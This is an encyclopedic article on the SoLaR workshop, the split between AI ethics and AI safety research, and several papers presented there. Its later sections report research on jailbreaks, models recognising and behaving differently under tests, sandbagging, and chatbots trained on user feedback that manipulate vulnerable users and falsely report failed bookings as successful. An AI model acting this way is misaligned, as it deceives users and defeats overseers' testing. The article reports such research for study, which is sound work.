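# The Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) workshop

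## The split between AI ethics and AI safety, and what a workshop can do about it

The Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) workshop is a one-day research meeting on the harms and risks of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It met at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, in December 2023 and December 2024, and at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in October 2025. The organizers listed dialogue between the AI safety and AI ethics communities as one of their goals on the NeurIPS page for *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2024). The two communities had quarrelled in public the year before.

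### Two research communities

AI ethics, also called FATE, is research on the fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics of AI systems. Most of it deals with harms that are already happening, such as face-recognition software that makes more errors on darker skin, or automated decisions that the people affected cannot appeal. AI safety is research on keeping AI systems reliable and under human direction, including work on catastrophic risk from systems more capable than today's.

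AI ethics and AI safety have different origins. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI ethics to applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. They trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried that a machine far more intelligent than people would escape their control, and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many members give very high priority to preventing human extinction. In 2016 a group of machine-learning researchers turned this worry into an engineering programme in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They asked how to keep a system from doing damage while pursuing its goal, from getting its reward by a trick, from experimenting dangerously while it learns and from failing in conditions unlike its training. They also asked how people can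 supervise work they don't have time to check fully.

When an AI system is harmful, a safety researcher will usually suspect the objective its designers gave it, while an ethics researcher will suspect the data, the company and the society that supplied both. The ethics researcher is taking a sociotechnical approach, which studies a technology together with the people and institutions around it. Both groups use "alignment" to mean making an AI system pursue what people intend or value, but ethics researchers want to settle first whose intentions and values it should pursue.

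The two fields also use different methods. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared thousands of papers and found that methods for involving affected people in a system's design appeared almost entirely in ethics research. Most work on mechanistic interpretability, which means reverse-engineering a model's internal computations, came from safety research. They also found that the fields have much in common. Researchers in both complain about opaque models, poor benchmarks and weak governance, and try to work out how a machine could learn human values.

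Where the two groups publish matters most for a workshop. AI ethics has two main conferences, both started in 2018: the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Its researchers submit papers to general machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, and often release new results first as preprints or posts on blogs and forums. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could take their sample of ethics papers from the FAccT and AIES proceedings, but for safety they had to extend an earlier collection by going through the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A researcher in either field can therefore spend a whole career without having a paper reviewed by someone from the other. Co-authorship is similarly divided, with Roytburg and Miller reporting that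 more than four in five collaborations stay within one community.

### The quarrel of 2023

The disagreement was already years old when an open letter brought it into the newspapers. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it. The letter mixes the concerns of both communities, warning of propaganda and lost jobs as well as nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

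The first footnote of the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" caused trouble because it cited four researchers in support of a description of AI that they reject. The letter claimed that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" pose profound risks, and the footnote cited both Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 FAccT paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model as a parrot because it strings likely words together without understanding what they mean.

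They answered on 31 March. They agreed with several of the recommendations and pointed out that they had made some of them first, such as marking synthetic media. But they wrote that these "are overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The summary of their reply on the website of Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, blames "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

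The two sides were closer on policy than their tone suggests. The letter also called for auditing, liability for harm and new regulators, which ethics researchers need not oppose. The four researchers disagreed with its account of where the danger comes from. The letter located it in "powerful digital minds", which implies slowing their development, while the four located it in companies, which implies holding them to account for what they have already sold. The letter's supporters also differed among themselves. In *FAQs about FLI's open letter calling for a pause* (2023), published on the same day as the four researchers' statement, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that some signatories disagreed with parts of its position, and it did not expect full consensus on all the difficult issues.

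Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in PopSci's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. But the signatories did not all come from one community. They include a vice president of Google's Center for Responsible AI and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, the philosopher who later co-wrote the comparison of the two fields described above.

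### The distraction argument and the complaint from the other side

Baker's objection is a version of what both sides now call the distraction argument, that attention to extinction draws money, talent and political effort away from people whom AI is harming today. Writing in *Scientific American*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender listed such harms, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software and routine discrimination in housing and health care. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial in *Nature*, argues that the image of an all-powerful machine makes nations race to own one, which brings investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argues that this image lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

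The safety side's first answer was that nobody has to choose between addressing extinction risk and addressing other harms from AI. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of confronting the risk to human existence while also grappling with misinformation and malicious use. That leaves open whether these efforts compete in practice.

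Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examined in more detail the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that such talk has four effects: it raises hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debate while asking to regulate themselves, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not yet exist. The second premise is that these effects distract from present harms. They doubt nearly every step. Investment did soar, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. Tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates by playing risks down, so talk of extinction isn't needed to explain the prominence of AI executives. And California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several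 bills on deepfakes but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models, the opposite of what the argument predicts.

These are fair points, though a few cases from American politics cannot support a general conclusion, and one of the paper's writers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute. The paper also concedes that some trade-offs are real, which matters more for researchers than for governors. A team has limited time, and removing biased and toxic text from a training set may be a priority on one view of the risk and close to useless on another.

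The evidence on public opinion is better. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe. They did not consistently lower concern about bias, misinformation or job losses, which stayed above concern about extinction on most measures. In the second experiment, however, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop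 in the third and largest experiment.

So the argument finds little support as a claim about what ordinary readers worry about. Its more serious version concerns institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as human, notes that the experiments count against distraction in individual minds but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Grants and doctoral students are scarce in a way that worry is not, and an ethics researcher who suspects that safety is absorbing them does not yet have an answer.

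Safety researchers and engineers also complain that ethics papers end in calls for justice or inclusivity that nobody can turn into a change to a model's architecture or training. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. It has some force against the more programmatic writing, and they can cite an article titled "The uselessness of AI ethics" in its support. But AI ethics researchers have also produced a lot of practical work, including datasheets, which document where a training set came from, and model cards, which record what a model is for and how well it performs on different groups of people. The argument also assumes that the remedy is a change to the model. Advice that a welfare office should not automate a decision at all may be right even though it gives an engineer nothing to implement.

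### Earlier proposals for reconciliation

Proposals to reconcile the two sides predate the quarrel of 2023, and their writers mostly described the split as one between "near-term" and "long-term" concerns. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described two seemingly separate communities and called on them to connect their work on immediate and more distant challenges. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, proposed replacing the two labels with four separate scales on which researchers would state their position: how advanced the AI systems they study are, how far ahead the effects lie, how certain those effects are and how extreme they are. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", under which people cooperate on a practical measure while still disagreeing about the reasons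 for it.

The four scales are useful because they can describe work that the old labels hide. For example, an unjust scoring system in use today could have distant effects by entrenching inequality for generations. Stix and Maas warned that public quarrels might lead policymakers to see competing interest groups instead of one body of experts, and the events of 2023 fit that prediction fairly well. The pause letter and the reply to it contained the basis for the kind of agreement Stix and Maas proposed, for instance on watermarking, but none followed. These proposals lacked a venue where researchers from each side would regularly have to read and judge papers from the other.

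### How a conference workshop works

A workshop is a small meeting attached to a large conference, with its own organizers, call for papers and review. Volunteers write proposals, and the conference chooses among them. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops from 477 submissions for its latest meeting. At least two reviewers assessed each proposal on criteria that included the originality of the topic, the quality of the speakers and organizers, and diversity. The conference then provides a room and a date and leaves the programme to the organizers, who invite speakers, recruit reviewers and decide which papers to accept. Accepted papers are usually presented as posters, with a few short talks.

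Workshops review papers quickly. SoLaR's third edition, in 2025, closed submissions on 27 June and sent out decisions on 24 July, less than four weeks later. The papers are usually non-archival, meaning that the workshop displays them and often posts them online but does not publish them in formal proceedings. Authors can therefore submit the same work to a journal or a full conference afterwards.

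A workshop is an easy place to try bringing ethics and safety researchers together, because nobody has to found a society or persuade an existing conference to change its standards. An ethics researcher can show unfinished work to a safety audience, collect objections and still submit the finished paper to FAccT. If the workshop fails, the organizers can decide not to apply again. But even a successful workshop has no secure future, because its organizers must compete for a place each time. The rules can also change. NeurIPS now allows at most eight organizers per workshop, while it listed twelve for SoLaR in 2024. A team that has to represent two communities has more use than most for the extra organizers.

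The same features make a workshop a weak source of career credit. A non-archival paper does not appear in any proceedings, and a hiring or promotion committee that counts publications will probably give it little weight until a full conference or a journal accepts it. Roytburg and Miller drew their co-authorship data from conference proceedings and acknowledge that they miss important work from workshops, so a collaboration that began and ended at SoLaR would not appear in their data. Attending also costs some researchers more than others. Many safety researchers already go to NeurIPS and can add a day at the workshop for very little, but a scholar whose field meets at FAccT and AIES has to pay for a separate trip to a conference where most of the programme is outside their subject.

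## The first workshop, December 2023

SoLaR first met on Saturday 16 December 2023 in New Orleans, on the last day of that year's NeurIPS conference. On the workshop's NeurIPS page, the organizers described an interdisciplinary gathering for responsible and ethical research on language models, and urged researchers to address risks from the early stages of development. They listed safety alongside fairness, equity, accountability and transparency as commitments that participants would share, and wrote only later of two communities that needed a dialogue. In 2023 they also encouraged submissions from philosophy, law and policy, and SoLaR's *Call for Papers* (2024) gave these fields their own track and reviewers.

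### The organizers

Twelve people ran the workshop, and most of them worked on machine learning. David Krueger had co-written a 2018 research agenda on reward modelling, in which a system learns its goal from people's judgements instead of from a rule written by a programmer. Samuel Bowman had led a 2022 study of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system on tasks that its supervisors cannot easily check. Usman Anwar later led a long survey of unsolved problems in the alignment and safety of language models, published in 2024.

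Su Lin Blodgett came from the other side. Her best-known paper, "Language (Technology) is Power" (2020), criticized research on bias in language technology for rarely explaining who a biased system harms and how. Alan Chan and Yawen Duan were somewhere between the two sides. With Krueger, they had published a paper at FAccT in June 2023 on the harms of AI systems that act with little supervision.

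The other six had worked on the general behavior of learning systems. Jakob Foerster studied how multiple systems learn to communicate and cooperate, Roberta Raileanu had helped teach language models to use tools, and Laura Ruis had tested whether models can infer what a speaker implies. Robert Kirk had measured how training on human feedback affects the variety of a model's answers. Xin Chen had worked on learning by imitation, and Kawin Ethayarajh had helped build a dataset of human preferences from votes on Reddit. Blodgett was the only organizer known mainly for work on bias, so that side was thinly represented for a workshop with these aims.

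### Six talks and a panel

Each invited speaker had forty minutes. Deborah Raji, who had audited commercial face-recognition systems for bias, was the closest to the FAccT tradition. Raji's talk, "Grounded Evaluations for Assessing Real-World Harms", was about evaluating AI systems by the harm they do in the world. Andy Zou and Owain Evans represented AI safety. Zou, who had co-written one of the year's most discussed papers on the weakness of chatbots' safety training, spoke on "Universal Jailbreaks". A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Evans asked whether language models can reason without chain-of-thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. This matters for oversight because people can check written steps for errors or deception, and they lose that check if a model can do the same reasoning without writing it out.

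The remaining speakers covered subjects that belong to neither community alone. Diyi Yang opened the day with *LLM As A Cultural Interlocutor?*, a talk on culture and what socially aware language technology requires in practice. Economist Anton Korinek's talk had both economic disruption and alignment in its title. Yejin Choi asked whether a language model can protect private information and serve people with different moral values.

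Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab, moderated the hour-long *Panel on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research* (2023). The panelists included David Bau, Roger Grosse, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and Stella Biderman. Bau works on interpretability, and Grosse on tracing a model's behaviour back to its training examples. Prabhakaran had studied disagreement among the people who label training data, and argued for looking beyond the majority vote. Biderman leads EleutherAI, a nonprofit that gives away language models and their training data.

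Two of the organizers, Chan and Krueger, had a paper on the programme that bears directly on the work of Biderman's organization, EleutherAI. With Benjamin Bucknall and Herbie Bradley, they argued that downloadable models become more hazardous as fine-tuning (further training for a new purpose) gets cheaper, because more malicious actors can afford it and responsibility for harm becomes diffuse. They acknowledged that they had not weighed the benefits of open release, which an organization such as EleutherAI would want to discuss first.

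### The accepted papers and the awards

The programme lists 60 papers and singles out 16 as spotlights. Brown University's computer science department reports 121 submissions (Brown CS, 2024), so the workshop accepted about half. The poster session lasted ninety minutes, and only three papers also got five-minute talks.

One of those talks went to the winners of the best paper award, Yong Zheng-Xin, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach. They showed that GPT-4's safety training worked less well in languages with little training data. The shortage of data had already disadvantaged speakers of those languages, and now it also posed a risk to everyone else.

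One of the other two talks, by Jan-Philipp Fränken and colleagues, described an AI assistant that inferred people's preferences by watching simulated players divide money. The assistant learned selfish and altruistic policies accurately but generalized poorly when the players divided grams of medicine instead. In the other talk, Anna Richter and colleagues presented a dataset of film subtitles in which experts had marked subtle misogyny.

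Four other papers, two spotlights and two posters, give a better idea of what the workshop could add to the quarrel described above.

### How a reward model handles disagreement

Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second system, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answers higher. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that score well. The reward model's training data includes the answers and the raters' choices, but not who made each choice or why.

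Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell presented "Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning" as a poster and gave the full version a new title. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but does not reach the reward model, such as the rater's income, a passing mistake or the instructions the rater was following. They proved that standard training then ranks answers by Borda count, a rule that voting theorists have studied for a long time. For a set of *n* answers, the Borda count of answer *a* is

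BC(*a*) = (1/*n*) × the sum, over every answer *b* in the set, of *p*(*a*, *b*),

where *p*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that a rater prefers *a* to *b*. It is an answer's average rate of winning. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random and a reward model flexible enough to learn any scores.

A comparison records which answer a rater prefers, but not by how much. Suppose that 100 raters compare answers A and B. For 51 of them A is mildly better, worth 1 to them while B is worth 0. The other 49 badly need B, which is worth 10 to them, while A is worth 0. A wins 51 per cent of the comparisons and gets the higher score, even though its average value is only 0.51 and B's is 4.9.

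More data would not help. If B had been worth 1 instead of 10 to the 49 raters, they would have made the same choices, but A would have had the higher average, at 0.51 against 0.49. So no method that learns from comparisons alone can always rank answers by average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general. They also show that the learned ranking agrees with the averages in the special case where the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer.

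With two answers the Borda count is a majority vote, but with three or more the two can differ. If a third answer, C, is added, the 51 raters might rank the answers A, B, C and the other 49 might rank them B, C, A. A then beats each rival 51 per cent of the time. B beats A 49 per cent of the time and always beats C, for an average of 74.5, so B wins although a majority prefers A. If the 51 raters falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 49, C's rises to 50, and A wins with 51. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count rewards this kind of misreporting, and the proof implies that RLHF does too. A group of raters who want a particular behaviour from a chatbot may do better by answering dishonestly.

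The paper gives the example of a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grants less, which slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms the students who need the money. An ethics researcher would recognize this as a majority overriding a minority, but here it follows from a theorem about the most widely used alignment technique and requires no prejudice in the code or ill will among the raters. Maximizing average value instead would give the most influence to whoever has the most extreme preferences, which the paper warns could also be dangerous.

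As a partial remedy, the three researchers trained reward models that estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range indicates that raters disagreed or were judging by different standards. They tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were mixed. The method thus detected the conflict between the two standards without labels showing which one each rater had used.

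They then gave the reward models pairs of one safe and one harmful answer. A standard model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer higher in 25 per cent of cases. A cautious version of the new method, which scored each answer by the bottom of its range, did so in 13 per cent, and its accuracy in recognizing helpful answers fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. Without this caution, the new method did worse than the standard model, at 32 per cent, so estimating a range is useful for finding disagreement, but people still have to decide how to handle it.

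### Training data as an archive

A language model learns from an enormous collection of text, its pretraining data, before any rater sees its answers. *An Archival Perspective on Pretraining Data*, a spotlight paper by Meera Desai, Abigail Jacobs and Dallas Card, compared these collections to archives. Irene Pasquetto joined them for the journal version, published in *Patterns* in 2024, four months after the workshop, in which they acknowledge the workshop as the paper's origin.

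Archivists call deciding what to keep "appraisal". They record where material came from and why they kept it, and over several decades they have come to worry about the "silences" of the archive, the people whose papers nobody kept. People who build training sets also appraise text, mostly with automatic filters, but they usually publish little about their reasons.

The builders of C4, a widely used collection of web pages, removed every page that contained a word on a list of "bad words". Later investigators found that this failed to remove much harmful language but disproportionately removed text that mentions sexual minorities or is written in African American English. Other builders keep pages that resemble text they consider good, such as Wikipedia. These filters tend to discard writing by people from poorer, less educated and rural areas. Desai and colleagues conclude that a filter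 for quality or toxicity always involves a judgement about whose language counts, even when its makers treat it as engineering.

Their second point is that people reuse datasets beyond their original purpose, even after the creators withdraw them. Academic researchers assembled BookCorpus to train a model that compared sentences. Google reused the dataset for BERT, an influential early language model, and others followed. Critics later found problematic content and probable breaches of copyright in it, and the original creators stopped distributing it, but copies remain available. A copyright complaint also forced the Pile, EleutherAI's 800-gigabyte collection, off the web, but developers still use it.

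The paper recommends better records of what builders excluded and why, search tools modelled on archivists' finding aids, and a say for the communities whose language is affected. The last is the hardest, because a collection of several terabytes is too large for any community to read, and Desai and colleagues concede that consultation can burden people who are already marginalized. They suggest that communities could instead help set the filters' criteria. BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers from 60 countries, partly took this approach when it built ROOTS, a collection covering 59 languages.

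Dataset builders have since made progress on copyright. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) is an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, large enough to train a capable model. An open licence gives developers permission to use a text, but it doesn't affect whose dialect a quality filter removes. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examines what developers disclose about their pretraining data from one model release to the next. It treats the acquisition of text, its processing and the properties of the resulting data as separate matters because a developer can disclose one without the others. It also argues that documents about a model's later training cannot replace an account of how the developer built the original model.

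### Who defines alignment

*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen et al., 2023) applied the ethics researchers' question of whose values AI should follow to the datasets that developers use for alignment. Hannah Rose Kirk of Oxford and colleagues borrowed the title from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau. An empty signifier is a word with no fixed meaning, which can unite people because each group gives it its own meaning. Laclau thought such words help to maintain power, since a group that supplies the meaning can present its particular interests as everyone's. Kirk and colleagues found that researchers use "alignment" to mean agreement with people's wants, intentions, goals, standards or idealized preferences, and sometimes the prevention of far-future catastrophe.

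Instructions for raters require two decisions: what the raters should judge and what the terms mean. The paper sorts datasets by these decisions. The dimensions that raters judge may be broad ("which answer is better?") or specific ("which is more harmless?"). The definitions may be prescriptive, with detailed guidelines that impose one reading, or descriptive, which leaves the reading to the rater.

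All four combinations occur in practice. OpenAI's researchers asked only for the better summary of a text but explained at length what makes a summary good, which is broad and prescriptive. Google's researchers, working on a dialogue model, named safety as a dimension and defined it by the company's own principles, which is specific and prescriptive. A public website where visitors vote for the better of two chatbots' answers is broad and descriptive. The Anthropic dataset in which Siththaranjan and colleagues detected hidden context is specific and descriptive, because Anthropic asked for helpfulness and harmlessness and let its raters interpret those words for themselves.

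Kirk and colleagues note that Anthropic's dataset does not account for who the raters were, although its meaning depends on them. If a small group of American contract workers supplies the definitions, a developer may export that group's values to the rest of the world as human values. The other poster's theorem about Borda counts describes mathematically how the majority within that group prevails.

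Kirk and colleagues ask researchers to choose one of the four combinations deliberately and report it, but they don't recommend any of them. They also doubt that people disagree about every case, since nearly everyone accepts that a chatbot should not try to kill people, and disputes arise over less clear-cut cases. Not recommending a combination makes the scheme acceptable to both communities, but it also limits what the scheme can do, because a company can accurately report that it defined safety by itself, for its own reasons, and still satisfy every request in the paper.

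### Testing what a model knows about itself

Rudolf Laine, Alexander Meinke and Owain Evans presented *Towards a Situational Awareness Benchmark for LLMs*, the spotlight paper most clearly about AI safety. They use "situational awareness" to mean a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, and its ability to draw conclusions from that knowledge. This makes an assistant more useful, but it could also undermine safety testing, because a model that recognizes a test can behave well during the test and differently afterwards.

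The benchmark had two parts. One tested whether a model can judge which things in the world it can influence. The other tested whether it can recognize the stage a given text probably came from: pretraining, fine-tuning, testing or deployment. Only the most capable models of 2023 did better than chance. When the prompt told a model that it was a language model, scores on the questions about influence rose by 9 to 21 percentage points, while the effect on recognizing stages was mixed. The gain suggests that some models had relevant knowledge that they did not apply without a reminder.

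Those scores are now out of date. Laine, Meinke, Evans and others published a much larger version of the benchmark in 2024, and by 2025 developers were discussing the concern behind it in their own safety reports. Anthropic reported that year that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety evaluations that it suspected it was being tested.

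## The second workshop in 2024 and the third in 2025

SoLaR returned to NeurIPS on Saturday 14 December 2024, in Vancouver. This time the organizers made addressing the split between the two communities part of the workshop's stated purpose. On the NeurIPS page, they said they wanted to highlight new research directions and encourage dialogue between communities, such as between AI safety and FATE, or between technical researchers and policy researchers.

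These are different gaps. Someone who measures gender bias and someone who studies jailbreaks can follow each other's experiments, even if they disagree about which problem matters more. A lawyer and an engineer who both fear catastrophic misuse may be unable to judge each other's papers.

### A changed team

Six of the twelve organizers from 2023 stayed: Anwar, Krueger, Chan, Duan, Robert Kirk and Chen. Bowman, Foerster, Raileanu, Ruis, Ethayarajh and Blodgett left. Blodgett had been the only organizer known mainly for work on bias.

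The newcomers partly made up for this. Maarten Sap had shown in 2019 that automatic hate-speech detectors wrongly flag tweets in African American English more often than other tweets. Yejin Choi, who had spoken at the first workshop, and Liwei Jiang had built Delphi, a system trained to predict people's moral judgements about everyday situations. Valentina Pyatkin had worked with both of them on a follow-up. Abulhair Saparov studied how language models reason, and Kayo Yin had worked on language technology for signed languages.

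The organizing team gained several people who study bias and values, while most of those who stayed had worked on safety or related topics. But the new members represented a narrow part of ethics research, since they mostly study values by building datasets and models. Four of them (Choi, Sap, Jiang and Pyatkin) co-wrote the same paper on the programme, about a system for moderating harmful requests. The organizers still came mainly from computer science, although they hoped to attract philosophers and lawyers.

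### The call for papers

Submissions could run to five pages, excluding references and appendices. Review was double-blind, so authors and reviewers did not know each other's names, and at least two reviewers read each paper. Authors could see the reviews. The organizers encouraged but did not require a "Social Impacts Statement" on the work's ethics and possible consequences for society. Because it was optional, the authors who most needed to write one were probably less likely to do so.

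There were no formal proceedings. Researchers could submit a scientific paper only if it had not already appeared in an archival venue, but they could submit it to a full conference at the same time. They could submit a position or policy paper even after publication, as long as the original venue was outside mainstream machine learning. A legal scholar could, for example, cut the argument of a published law-review article to five pages and present it to engineers who were unlikely to have read the original.

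The organizers divided submissions into two tracks with separate reviewer pools. The technical track was mainly for quantitative work, such as experiments, algorithms and mathematical theory. The sociotechnical track was mainly for qualitative analysis, policy proposals and conceptual work on how language models affect society. As a rough guide, the organizers told authors that a paper suitable for FAccT or AIES would also suit the sociotechnical track. Position papers could go to either track.

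This division separates papers by method more than by community. An algorithm for reducing gender bias would normally go to the same pool as a new jailbreak, and a proposal for regulating catastrophic risk to the same pool as an interview study of content moderators. But the two communities tend to use different methods, so the division still keeps many of their papers apart. The FAccT guideline makes the border less clear, because FAccT also publishes plenty of quantitative research on fairness. Such a paper could reasonably have gone to either track.

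The organizers gave no reason for the separate reviewer pools, but a good argument for them is that reviewers tend to ask for what their own field regards as evidence. A machine-learning reviewer may reject a legal argument because it has no experiments, and a philosopher may praise an experiment without noticing that the test questions were in the training data. When a paper has only two reviewers, a reviewer from the wrong field provides half of the assessment. The workshop met at an engineers' conference, so ethics researchers would have particular reason to stay away if engineers decided whether their work was rigorous.

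The argument against separate reviewer pools is that reviewing is the one part of a workshop where a researcher has to read a stranger's paper closely and respond in writing. With separate pools, an engineer can review for SoLaR without ever assessing a policy paper, and nobody with technical training has to check whether a policy proposal rests on a mistake about how the models work. Likewise, a technical paper can report a reduction in "harm" and have no reviewer equipped to question how it defines harm. This is a real drawback for a workshop whose stated aim was dialogue, though mixed reviewing could easily have produced a programme with fewer ethics papers.

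### Five speakers and an argument about AGI

The speakers were a more even mix than in 2023. Been Kim was known for explaining a model's decisions through concepts that people understand. Zico Kolter had co-written the jailbreak research that Andy Zou presented at the first workshop, and had joined OpenAI's board that August. Peter Henderson had trained in law and computer science.

Rida Qadri had led a FAccT study of how people in South Asia view image generators' depictions of their cultures. One abstract on SoLaR's speakers page, almost certainly Qadri's, called for community-based studies of how people imagine and use AI. It also criticized evaluation metrics that miss the nuances of the social behaviour they are meant to measure, and proposed interfaces that encourage users to question the technology and playfully subvert it.

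The last speaker, Hannah Rose Kirk, had led the 2023 paper on "alignment" as an empty signifier and now worked at the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Kirk's talk, "A Tale of Two RCTs", was about how to gather rigorous evidence on the effects of the most advanced AI on society. RCTs are randomized controlled trials, in which researchers assign people to groups by chance and compare the results. Kirk is hard to place in either community because she studies whose values a model serves, but does so at a safety institute and with the methods of a medical trial.

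An hour-long panel followed on whether it is socially responsible to keep pursuing more capable, more general models with "AGI-like" abilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, and several leading companies aim to build it. The panel brought the question of the 2023 pause letter to both communities. A safety researcher might answer no because nobody knows how to control such a system, and an ethics researcher because the pursuit concentrates power and exploits workers. They could then support the same restriction for different reasons, the kind of agreement Stix and Maas had proposed.

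No written record of the panelists or their arguments has turned up, so it is unknown whether anything like that happened. The hosts of a podcast on AI research spent about 17 minutes on the discussion eight days later, and the notes to muckraikers' *NeurIPS 2024 Wrapped* (2024) describe it as "a spicy SoLaR panel", which at least suggests open disagreement.

### The accepted papers

The programme lists 71 papers, eleven more than the year before, but six spotlights, down from sixteen. The schedule had six short contributed talks, up from three. Several papers dealt with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test and so hides what it can do. Others measured gender bias in job-interview answers, adapted a test of social stigma to Spanish and Japanese, or translated low-resource Indonesian languages. Several others covered policy, including two on who is liable when an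 AI agent causes damage and one urging governments to monitor AI systems after release.

One spotlight, "Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI", addressed the weakness of safety training in some languages, as the previous year's best paper had. Arturs Kanepajs, Vladimir Ivanov and Richard Moulange tested models in the official languages of the European Union and used the results to develop proposals for EU policy. In another spotlight, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues reported that they had mostly failed to make images that jailbreak one model and also work on others.

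### Manipulating the users who can be manipulated

The spotlight paper most relevant to both communities was "Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback", by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues. Chatbot developers have reason to train models on ordinary users' reactions, such as a thumbs up, as well as on paid raters' judgements. Williams and colleagues studied what a model learns when it is rewarded for users' approval.

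Models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to get approval by manipulation and deception. The settings included conversations about personal problems and requests to book travel. In the personal conversations, the models encouraged harmful habits in users who wanted to hear that those habits were fine. As booking assistants, they learned to report success when the booking had failed, because users gave their ratings before finding out.

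The researchers also varied the share of users who were open to manipulation. Even when it was only 2 per cent, a model could learn to recognize and manipulate those users while behaving properly with the rest.

Some invented numbers show why training can reward this. Suppose that a proper answer earns an average rating of 0.6 from everyone, while a manipulative one earns 0.9 from vulnerable users and 0.1 from the others. A model that always answers properly averages 0.6, and one that manipulates everybody averages about 0.12. A model that manipulates only the vulnerable 2 per cent gets

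0.98 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.606.

The gain is tiny, but nothing in the ratings offsets it. The behaviour is also hard to catch, because an auditor who reads 50 random conversations has a 36 per cent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

The researchers tried two remedies, adding ordinary safety training and using another model to filter out bad answers during training. Both helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes making the model's manipulation subtler.

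The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. The researchers decided what vulnerable users are like and how they reward flattery, and real people may be harder to read or quicker to notice manipulation. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often commercial chatbots manipulate users this way.

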